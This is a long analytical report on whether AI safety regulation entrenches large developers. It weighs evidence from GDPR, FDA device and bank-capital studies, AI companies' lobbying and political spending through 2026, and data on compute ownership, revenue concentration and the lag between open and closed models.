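### Website technology after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts how companies of any size use personal data, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

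Most websites rely on outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics, video and other services. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked the vendors of 27,303 popular websites. They scanned the sites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to be French. They could not observe prices or revenue, so they defined a vendor's market share as its share of all links between websites and vendors.

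A week after the law took effect, the average website had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4. The HHI for the whole market rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, because websites mostly kept the biggest vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook in the calculation, the HHI fell by 6%.

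By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and the overall index had both returned to roughly their starting levels. The effect lasted longer in advertising, which regulators had criticised most. The advertising index rose by 25% in the first week, from 348 to 436, and was still 6% above its starting point after 27 weeks. Even at its peak it was far below 2,500, although Johnson and colleagues warn that such a broad category can look more competitive than it is.

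They compared the same websites before and after the deadline, with no control group, because the law also changed how sites outside Europe behaved. The short-run effect is still convincing, since most of the drop in vendors came within days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret because websites had already been adding vendors for years, and because regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so many sites may have concluded they could safely ignore the law. Stricter enforcement might have made the increase in concentration last. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration among vendors increased.

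The index rose by 25 points both among sites that used a consent tool and among sites that did not. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the websites' own choices drove the increase, rather than users consenting more readily to familiar names. A website may prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems less of a legal risk. AI customers could reason the same way. A hospital that fears being sued over an unsafe model may buy from a famous developer, even if the law exempts smaller developers.

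### Apps after the GDPR

The GDPR may have done more lasting damage to small app developers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third, from 2.8 million in late 2017 to fewer than 2 million a year later. After the law took effect, the number of new apps fell by 47% and was still low in 2020. Many of the missing apps would probably have been popular, because the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%.

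The apps that left had only about 3.3% of usage. If their users had moved to the remaining apps in proportion to those apps' size, each remaining app's share would have grown by a factor of about 1.034, and the HHI would have risen by only about 7%. A market can therefore lose a third of its products with little change in measured concentration. The loss of new apps matters more for competition, since some of them might have grown into serious rivals.

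Janßen and colleagues had no control group either. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. The researchers saw this as a sign that the law had worldwide effects, but the same pattern would be expected if something else had caused the disappearances.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, proposed another cause, which was that Google had begun to remove outdated and low-quality apps from its store. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, and the total number of apps in Apple's store did not drop similarly. Janßen and colleagues had considered some of Google's other clean-ups and judged that they came too early or too late to matter. They also found that apps that asked for sensitive permissions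 were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter. But Google was also removing apps that broke its own privacy rules, so this finding does not settle whether the law or Google's clean-up was the cause.

The estimate that the GDPR removed a third of all apps is therefore probably too high. If Kollnig and Binns are right about the disappearances, Google removed more apps by changing its store's rules than the GDPR did. The fall in new apps is better evidence, because it also happened in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up could not have caused it. It is still uncertain how much of that fall was due to the law.

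### Prior approval of medical devices

American rules for medical devices are a closer parallel to licensing AI models than the GDPR is, because they often require a company to get permission before launching a product, which the GDPR did not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each type of device into one of three classes. Makers of Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and full approval, at an average cost of $75 million according to a survey of manufacturers. For Class II, a maker usually has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which cost an average of $24 million and delayed sales by ten months. Class I generally requires only registration.

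*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines what happened when the FDA moved established types of medical devices into a less strict class. It compares them with similar devices whose class did not change, and the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. This makes its results more credible than those of the GDPR studies.

When devices moved from Class III to Class II, the number of new firms entering rose by 600%, from about one per device type every ten years to about seven. The firms with the least experience of FDA review increased their device submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. Moving devices from Class II to Class I raised the number of new firms filing patents by 72%. The prices of medical procedures that used those devices fell by 32% when a language model matched devices to procedures, and by about 14% when human experts did. The increases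 in entry persisted.

These results are the best statistical evidence for the critics' claim about competition. Strict approval rules kept firms out and were hardest on firms with little experience dealing with the regulator. But the Class III result rests on only 12 reclassified device types, which the FDA had chosen because they seemed less risky than others in their class. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Fiedler doubted that the result would apply to other Class III devices.

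The effects on safety are less certain. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries when devices moved to Class II, but a decline when they moved to Class I. One explanation is that makers of Class I devices lost a legal defence that FDA clearance had given them, and so faced more risk from lawsuits. Safety improved most at large firms, which could afford to pay damages. Fiedler noted that the FDA began collecting more injury reports around the time of many of these changes, which makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable.

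Rogers's estimates also varied with the age of the device type, and relaxing the rules tended to make newer types less safe and older ones safer. The turning point was about 30 years after a type's introduction for the move from Class III to Class II, and about 63 years for the move from Class II to Class I. Frontier AI is much younger than that. The study therefore supports relaxing approval once people understand how a technology fails, but gives little support for doing without approval before then. It also suggests that Dickinson's preferred alternative, general liability law, works best against companies rich enough to pay for the harm they cause.

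### A rule for the largest banks

Andreessen cited the growth of the biggest American banks since the Dodd-Frank Act as evidence that regulation protects large firms. Another rule that followed the financial crisis had the opposite effect on lending to companies. From 2016, the Federal Reserve required the eight US banks whose failure would most endanger the financial system to hold extra capital, called a surcharge, to absorb losses.

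Favara, Ivanov and Rezende (2019), in *GSIB Surcharges and Bank Lending*, compared these eight banks with 24 other large banks between 2014 and 2017. They looked at how much different banks lent to the same company in the same year, so changes in the company's need for credit could not explain the results. For each percentage point of surcharge, the affected banks reduced their loan commitments by about 4% relative to the others. The other banks' share of a company's borrowing rose by about one percentage point, and companies' total borrowing did not fall.

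The largest banks therefore lost some business under the rule, but their customers had no less credit available. Favara and colleagues caution that the economy was growing in these years, and that companies might find it harder to switch banks in a recession. *GSIB status and corporate lending* found that some borrowers could not switch easily. When international regulators designated a bank as systemically important, the bank cut a common type of loan to risky companies by 8%, and those companies grew more slowly than similar ones that borrowed elsewhere. The cuts seemed to result from closer supervision rather than the extra capital.

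The rivals that gained each had at least $50 billion in assets, so the surcharge is evidence that a rule aimed at the largest firms can help mid-sized competitors, but not that it brings new firms into the market. Favara and colleagues also warn that moving loans to less strictly regulated banks could make the financial system less stable. Dangerous AI work could likewise move to developers that a law exempts.

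### How far the results carry over to AI

The GDPR applied to one-person app businesses, while laws such as SB 53 place their main duties on a few very large developers. The GDPR studies therefore probably overstate the harm that these AI laws do to small competitors, and the bank surcharge is a better comparison. The results for medical devices are more relevant to the approval that the MONITOR Act would require.

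Even so, the device results may overstate how much the cost of approval would deter AI developers. Spending $75 million could ruin a start-up with one device, but it would add less than 4% to the cost of a $2 billion frontier model. However, the results may understate how much slow approval would harm AI developers. A device maker can recover from a ten-month wait because a successful device may sell for many years, whereas a frontier model can fall behind its rivals within months.

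The small number of frontier developers is another reason to expect larger effects. Google's store could lose hundreds of thousands of little-used apps with hardly any change in the HHI. If a market of five equal firms loses one, the index rises from 2,000 to 2,500. A rule that deterred a single serious competitor could therefore raise concentration more than the loss of all those apps.

None of these industries has a close equivalent of open weights. A web vendor could respond to the GDPR by collecting less data or hiring lawyers, but an open-weight developer would have no similar way to adapt to a duty to control every copy of its model. The studies would therefore understate the harm from such a duty.

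A company's market share can grow while its reach shrinks. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the total number of links between websites and vendors fell. Facebook's share of those links rose from 3.4% to 3.6%, but the proportion of websites that used it fell from 50% to 45%. The HHI also does not measure government power, so these studies cannot show whether enforcing AI rules would give a state more control over its population.

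## What AI companies have lobbied for

The theory of regulatory capture predicts that an industry will lobby for rules it would profit from. AI companies have now taken positions on enough laws to test this prediction. Start-up investors have opposed most of the laws, as the theory predicts. But the largest developers, apart from Anthropic, also opposed the strictest ones, and they have rarely asked for the licences that critics warned about.

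### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The critics' best evidence is from 2023. In May, Altman proposed a licensing requirement to the Senate, and nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them.

In Europe, however, OpenAI had already asked for lighter rules. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a paper on the draft AI Act, and *Time* magazine published the paper the following June. Legislators were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on documentation, data quality and human oversight. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. The version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 left general-purpose models out of that category and gave their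 developers separate duties. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon said it had no plans to leave.

The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since Altman wanted licences for models more powerful than GPT-3. But the European duties would have applied to a product that OpenAI was already selling, while a licence would mainly have affected future models. The high-risk category would have been harder on small rivals, so a company that wanted any available barrier against newcomers would have welcomed it, but OpenAI seems to have cared more about its own costs.

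Developers of open-weight models also lobbied in Brussels. In late 2023 Mistral, a French open-weight start-up, pressed for light regulation of general-purpose models, and the French government took a similar position. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites Mistral as an example of the revolving door between government and industry, because Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to the company and a shareholder. Small companies can therefore seek influence over regulation in the same ways as large ones, as Stigler expected.

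### State laws in the United States

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that would have made developers partly responsible for modified copies of their models. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of the state. Meta said the bill would discourage open releases. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it as a threat to start-ups.

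Anthropic first asked for changes to California's SB 1047, including reducing the state's power to act before harm occurred and dropping the plan for a new state agency for frontier models. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August 2024 Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its direct costs would have fallen on the companies that fought it. Their opposition is evidence against the idea that leading developers welcome any safety rule as protection from start-ups, though they may still welcome rules they can meet cheaply.

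SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law, met less resistance. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta called the law a positive step after it passed. Trade associations that represent Google, Meta and other large companies opposed it. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs praised the provisions for start-ups, but said that regulating how developers build AI would still entrench the biggest companies. Since SB 53 places its main duties on large companies, that objection makes sense only as a worry about later laws or about start-ups that grow large enough to face those duties.

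| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Open-weights letter (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for EU or federal commitments to count as compliance | Signed after launch |
| Google | Opposed | Trade associations opposed | Signed after launch |
| Meta | Opposed | Trade associations opposed; Meta welcomed it after passage | Signed at launch |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | Endorsed | Did not sign |
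| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Signed at launch |

The companies also fought over whether states should regulate AI. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz supported the idea, while Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban as too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's amended RAISE Act while asking for a national standard.

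### Election spending in 2025 and 2026

Most of the known political money came from opponents of state regulation. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The group reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Meta set up separate super PACs to support candidates friendly to AI and had put about $65 million into them by February 2026.

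That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two efforts opposed to state regulation had about $190 million by early 2026, more than nine times Anthropic's donation. The comparison is rough, because Public First Action had other donors and the groups did not all spend their money on the same races. Still, if large developers and their investors expected strict regulation to make them richer, more of this money would probably have gone to its supporters.

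The donors did not oppose all regulation. Leading the Future wanted a single national framework, and a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws could serve the industry very well. Birhane and colleagues count campaign money as one way companies capture regulation, whatever the donors want. They also mention the $250 million that Musk gave to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Musk had supported SB 1047 only months earlier, so a donor's spending does not always indicate his position on a particular safety bill.

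### Two studies of industry influence

In interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 experts on US AI policy what outcomes would amount to regulatory capture, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Such rules could overemphasise catastrophic risk at the expense of competition, or innovation at the expense of safety.

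Agenda-setting was the most common channel of influence, coming up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company sets the agenda when it influences which problems officials think deserve attention, before anyone drafts a rule. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and information management in 9. Two channels came up in 7 interviews each: influence through the media, and what Wei and colleagues call cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people whose standing they admire.

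Interviews are a good way to discover how influence works, especially when it leaves few public records, but they cannot establish how often it succeeds. An expert who has watched companies set the agenda may not know whether a law would have been different without them. A different group of 17 interviewees, with more start-up founders or open-source developers, might also have worried more about excessive regulation. The study appeared in October 2024, before SB 53 and the disputes of 2026.

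Birhane and colleagues compiled a list of 27 patterns of capture in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research and exaggerating what AI can do. They looked for these patterns in 100 news articles and found 249 cases. They drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that the team had collected in its own reading. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. An initial search had returned 24,629 results, which the team narrowed down by source, words in the title and its own judgement of relevance.

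The most frequent cases were attempts to shape public debate, followed by companies breaking, evading or stretching laws on antitrust, privacy, copyright or labour. In 49 articles, the researchers also found arguments that served to justify capture, which they sorted into 11 types. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are needless red tape. Others concerned the national interest, competitiveness and inconsistent rules. None of the 11 types was the argument that AI is so dangerous that the government must license it, although the earliest period studied included the British summit on AI safety.

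This evidence supports the experts' fear of weak regulation, but the numbers make that support look stronger than it is. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the team's own set of articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories, so how common a kind of influence looks can depend largely on how researchers choose articles. Reuters also reports events, so it can cover a lobbyist's private meeting only if somebody reveals it.

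The coding required a lot of judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles independently. They identified exactly the same patterns in 21 articles, agreed on at least one pattern in another 44, and agreed on none in 35. They then discussed each disagreement until they agreed or dropped the case. Discussion can correct oversights, but a different pair of readers might have settled on a different total.

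The definition of capture is also much broader than Stigler's. It covers, for example, a company training a model on copyrighted books without permission, which may break the law but doesn't involve persuading anyone to write a rule in the company's favour. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot show whether these tactics changed any regulation. The 249 cases are best read as a catalogue of methods. Some of these could help incumbents raise barriers, such as setting technical standards in consortia that leave out other interested parties.

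### Warnings about open-weight models

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading closed developers, came closer to the behaviour that capture theory predicts. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Both stood to gain, because more scrutiny of those models would make it harder for some competitors to release them. OpenAI wanted a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly, and said it saw open source as part of wider access to AI. It had not explained how open weights would fit into the framework.

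OpenAI also warned against distillation. US officials accused Chinese companies of using American models' outputs to build cheap competitors, and the US trade representative called this intellectual property theft. Advocates of open models feared that a crackdown could also restrict models developers had built independently. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a serious problem for researchers.

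Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how strictly the government should regulate companies like themselves. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports on the findings, and civil penalties that the state attorney general could seek in court. Some weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. If both companies only wanted expensive rules to keep out newcomers, OpenAI should have preferred the stricter version. Its choice fits its earlier record of supporting regulation in general but resisting the costly parts. Anthropic's choice could reflect concern about safety, a calculation that it could pass the tests more easily than its rivals, or both.

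### Who signed the open-weights letter

Reports conflict about who signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter defending open weights, because the list of signatories kept growing. The original version, dated 24 July 2026, has 25 signatories, not including OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Anthropic. The news site State of AI was therefore right at first that OpenAI and Google had not signed.

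Both signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 28 July Amazon had also signed, and State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) counted more than 50 names. Microsoft's official signature page listed more than 270 as of 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. The page doesn't date individual signatures and still shows the original date of 24 July, so readers can easily mistake the August list for the first one. Neither list includes Anthropic or Apple, so "Everyone" in the State of AI title is an exaggeration.

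OpenAI signed within days of warning about open-weight models, which suggests that it gave up little by signing. The signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and a company can agree with that and still want testing before release. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept legal action against unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. OpenAI and a start-up that distils other companies' models could each read that passage as support for its own position.

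### What the signatories stood to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and a company benefits when products used with its own become cheaper. Suppose a hospital has $1 million to spend on AI. If it buys a closed service and the developer keeps half for research and profit, $500,000 pays for computing. If it downloads a free model, it can spend nearly the full $1 million on computing. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) also notes that wider adoption of open models could increase chip sales. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which asks for regulatory support for open models as "defensive assets".

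Other signatories had similar reasons. Dell sells servers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power and can earn money from whichever model a customer chooses. They also own stakes in developers of closed models, Microsoft in OpenAI and the other two in Anthropic, so they could profit whether customers chose open or closed models. Perplexity and Replit build products on AI models and would gain if models became cheaper.

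The first list was less varied than it looks, because several of its companies shared investors. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in at least four of the other 24 signatories, namely Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Replit and Arena. Nvidia had invested in Mistral, Reflection, Perplexity and Hugging Face. Non-profit signatories such as Mozilla had less money at stake, though one of them, the Linux Foundation, receives much of its funding from technology companies.

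The signatories also asked policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. Much of the public money spent on computing would go to companies that sell chips, servers and cloud services. In Stigler's terms, this is a request for a subsidy that several signatories would share. It could still be good policy, for the same reasons as Konwinski's research commons, but these companies wanted something from the government just as Anthropic did.

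Anthropic and OpenAI had the opposite interest. Axios pointed out that if open models win, AI will become more like a commodity, which could reduce the two companies' profit margins just as they prepared to go public. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A free model nearly as good as Claude, Anthropic's main product, would threaten that value.

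Amodei's three requests in July would affect competitors differently. Controls on chip exports would slow Chinese developers, several of which release open weights, and would cost Nvidia sales. Action against distillation would protect Anthropic's investment in its models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found this complaint hard to reconcile with lawsuits accusing AI companies of training on pirated books. It also observed that Anthropic sells models to the US government, including for defence, so Anthropic's argument about China is about which state should have powerful AI, not about safety as such. Mandatory testing would burden Anthropic as well as its rivals. Amodei wanted less capable models from startups and academics exempted, and conceded that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses.

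The two camps therefore had comparable commercial motives. Nvidia and the cloud companies wanted models to be cheap and plentiful, and Anthropic wanted to protect models that were expensive to build. But Amodei declined to support a ban that would have shielded Anthropic from Chinese competitors, which is some evidence that the company was not simply seeking protection.

### Pacing and the antitrust exemption

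In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. In September, he went further than asking for tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow improvements to their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and that commercial competition could produce a race to the bottom. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture.

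Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that held every company to the same rate would preserve Anthropic's lead. Altman and Musk responded favourably even though their companies were behind. They may have shared Amodei's concern about safety or wanted relief from the cost of keeping up.

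Developers that agree on a slower pace could break US competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a good purpose is not always a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society said price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). A company that slows down on its own does not need a waiver.

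Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow development. They claimed this harmed people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan reported that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements. Those statements alone are weak evidence of a pact, because a company can publicly praise a rival's proposal without agreeing to carry it out.

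A hypothetical example shows why the request worries people who have no objection to safety rules. Suppose four companies each spend $20 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with one another. If all four cut this in half, each saves $10 billion without losing customers to the others. Subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. Society may gain time to make AI safer, but the companies would profit from the agreement even if the danger were imaginary. Such an agreement would be much closer to Andreessen's "cartel" than licensing was, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

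The saving would also be hard to keep. A fifth company outside the agreement could go on spending $20 billion and overtake the other four. The four would then have a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to ask the government to make the agreement binding on every company.

Sharing information about threats is much less worrying. If one company discovers that hackers have bypassed its safeguards, the others can use the warning without agreeing on prices, products or release dates. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill, introduced in July by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for such sharing. Congress created a similar exemption in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Such an exemption would not cover an agreement on pace.

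Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed ways to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. By November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion, or whether coordinated slowdowns needed special protection.

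The government could avoid most of the problem by setting the pace itself, since companies that obey a legal limit do not have to agree on one with their competitors. This would take the decision away from the companies that profit from it, but give officials the power over the industry's leaders that critics of the SAFE AI Act fear. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Voluntary steps do not need an exemption either, but they put a company at a greater disadvantage if its rivals do not follow.

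### The rules that large developers sought and fought

Large developers have most consistently fought rules that could expose them to lawsuits, delay their products or let outsiders judge their work. OpenAI resisted the high-risk category in Europe, joined Google and Meta in opposing SB 1047, and chose the Massachusetts bill that lacked regular outside testing. Large developers have been more willing to accept disclosure rules, which mostly require them to publish what they already write for internal use. Most have also wanted a federal law to replace at least some state laws. Anthropic's draft bill included such a provision, although the company had opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

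Closed developers have pushed hardest for rules that mainly burden others, such as action against distillation and, in Anthropic's case, limits on chip exports. These rules fit the theory of regulatory capture better than SB 53 does, because they would hold back competitors. They may still be justified, particularly if an authoritarian government would otherwise get the most powerful AI. The antitrust exemption would instead free companies from an existing rule that protects their customers.

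Anthropic is the main exception to the industry's preference for light regulation. It has supported outside testing, penalties and disclosure requirements that apply to itself, but it also weakened SB 1047 and drafted a federal bill that safety advocates considered too lenient. Its record is too mixed to support the claim that it wants rules only it could meet.

The record supports the experts in Wei's study more than it supports Andreessen. Companies with influence have mostly used it to weaken safety rules or direct them at others. But almost all the bills they fought over were about disclosure, testing or liability, so their positions reveal little about how they would treat a licence requirement that was close to becoming law. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement could be a more direct test. If the leading developers support it and smaller ones oppose it, the critics' original prediction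 will look much stronger.

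## How concentrated AI is without strict regulation

No American developer has ever needed a licence to train a frontier model, and the safety laws in force in the United States mostly require disclosure. By late 2026, models were fairly widely spread, since anyone could download one about three months behind the best closed models on public tests. But two companies took most of the revenue of AI start-ups, and five owned most of the world's AI chips. Safety law cannot have caused most of that concentration, though strict licensing could add to it.

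### Training costs and chips

Developers rarely publish what a model cost, so outsiders estimate how much computation it took and what that computation cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training GPT-4 (March 2023) took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Its estimate for Grok 4, which Musk's xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 24 times as much, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. At about $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, the price in the earlier example, training Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million. Staff, data and failed experiments add to that cost, which helps explain why Konwinski put the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

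Anthropic's contracts now involve much larger sums. A company filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $110 billion a year. The money pays for serving customers as well as for training, so it is not the price of entering the market. But a newcomer would need similar sums to match Anthropic at both, and no safety law imposes that cost.

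Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds around 25%, mostly in chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI tracked who acquired chips from five manufacturers and converted them to a common unit based on each chip's top speed. The data leave out some owners, and top speed is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is.

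The HHI cannot exceed 100 times the largest firm's percentage share. If Google is the largest owner of chips, with 25%, the HHI for chip ownership is at most 2,500, the 2010 threshold for a highly concentrated market. By that standard, chip ownership is still moderately spread, though it is becoming more concentrated.

Owning chips also differs from using them. Epoch AI explains that Google divides its capacity among its AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mainly on other companies' chips, so a developer can currently reach the frontier without owning chips if it can afford to rent them. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers do not use much of the world's AI computing capacity, but expects that they may take a far larger share within a few years.

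Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions are meant to protect national security rather than to make models safer, but they also keep hardware away from some of the American companies' strongest rivals. The critics are therefore right that state power can concentrate AI, although many of them make that complaint about licensing and testing.

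### Revenue

In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together earned 89% of AI start-up revenue, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. Even if the two split that share equally, the HHI among start-ups would be at least 3,960, well above the 2010 threshold. These figures leave out Google, Meta and Microsoft, so the whole AI market is less concentrated.

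OpenAI and Anthropic were both growing extremely fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares their run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year. In August 2026, OpenAI's was over $40 billion and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion, up from a combined $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion by the end of October, EconoTimes reported from the filing. In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's at about $70 billion. That would mean OpenAI's run rate grew by up to 75% in three months, so the estimate should be treated with caution.

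High concentration has not protected the leader, however. Anthropic had a run rate of only $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 and overtook OpenAI within about a year and a half, partly because investors and cloud companies financed it and because no official had to approve its models first. A critic of licensing can fairly cite this as competition that a slow approval process might have prevented. But Anthropic was already an established developer in 2025. Its rise shows that one large company can overtake another, which is easier than entering the market from outside.

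### The lag between open and closed models

A better measure of concentration than market share is how long it takes before people can download a model as good as the best closed one, because market share does not show how much an ordinary user could accomplish without the leading companies.

Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. For each day, it identified the most recent leading model that the best open-weight model had caught up with. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index on many random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six months.

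Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, which measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 93 days behind on that date, up from 64 when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

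Other estimates of the lag are longer. CAISI judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, using data from the testing organisation METR. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and signed the July letter in favour of open weights, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

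| When | Source and ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI, general | Best available | 3 months on average |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, general | Best available | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| April 2026 | CAISI, general | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, length of task | Best available | 4.4 months |
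| October 2026 | Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka, general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka, general | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |

The shorter estimates probably understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers try harder to raise their scores on public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders can't include them in an index. Based on the last two rows, the lag for Americans would roughly double, from three months to six, if the US government barred them from using Chinese models.

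The faster AI progresses, the more power a lead of a few months gives. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks almost 2.8 times as long. Open models could then fall further behind in capability even if the lag in months stayed the same.

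### Kimi K3

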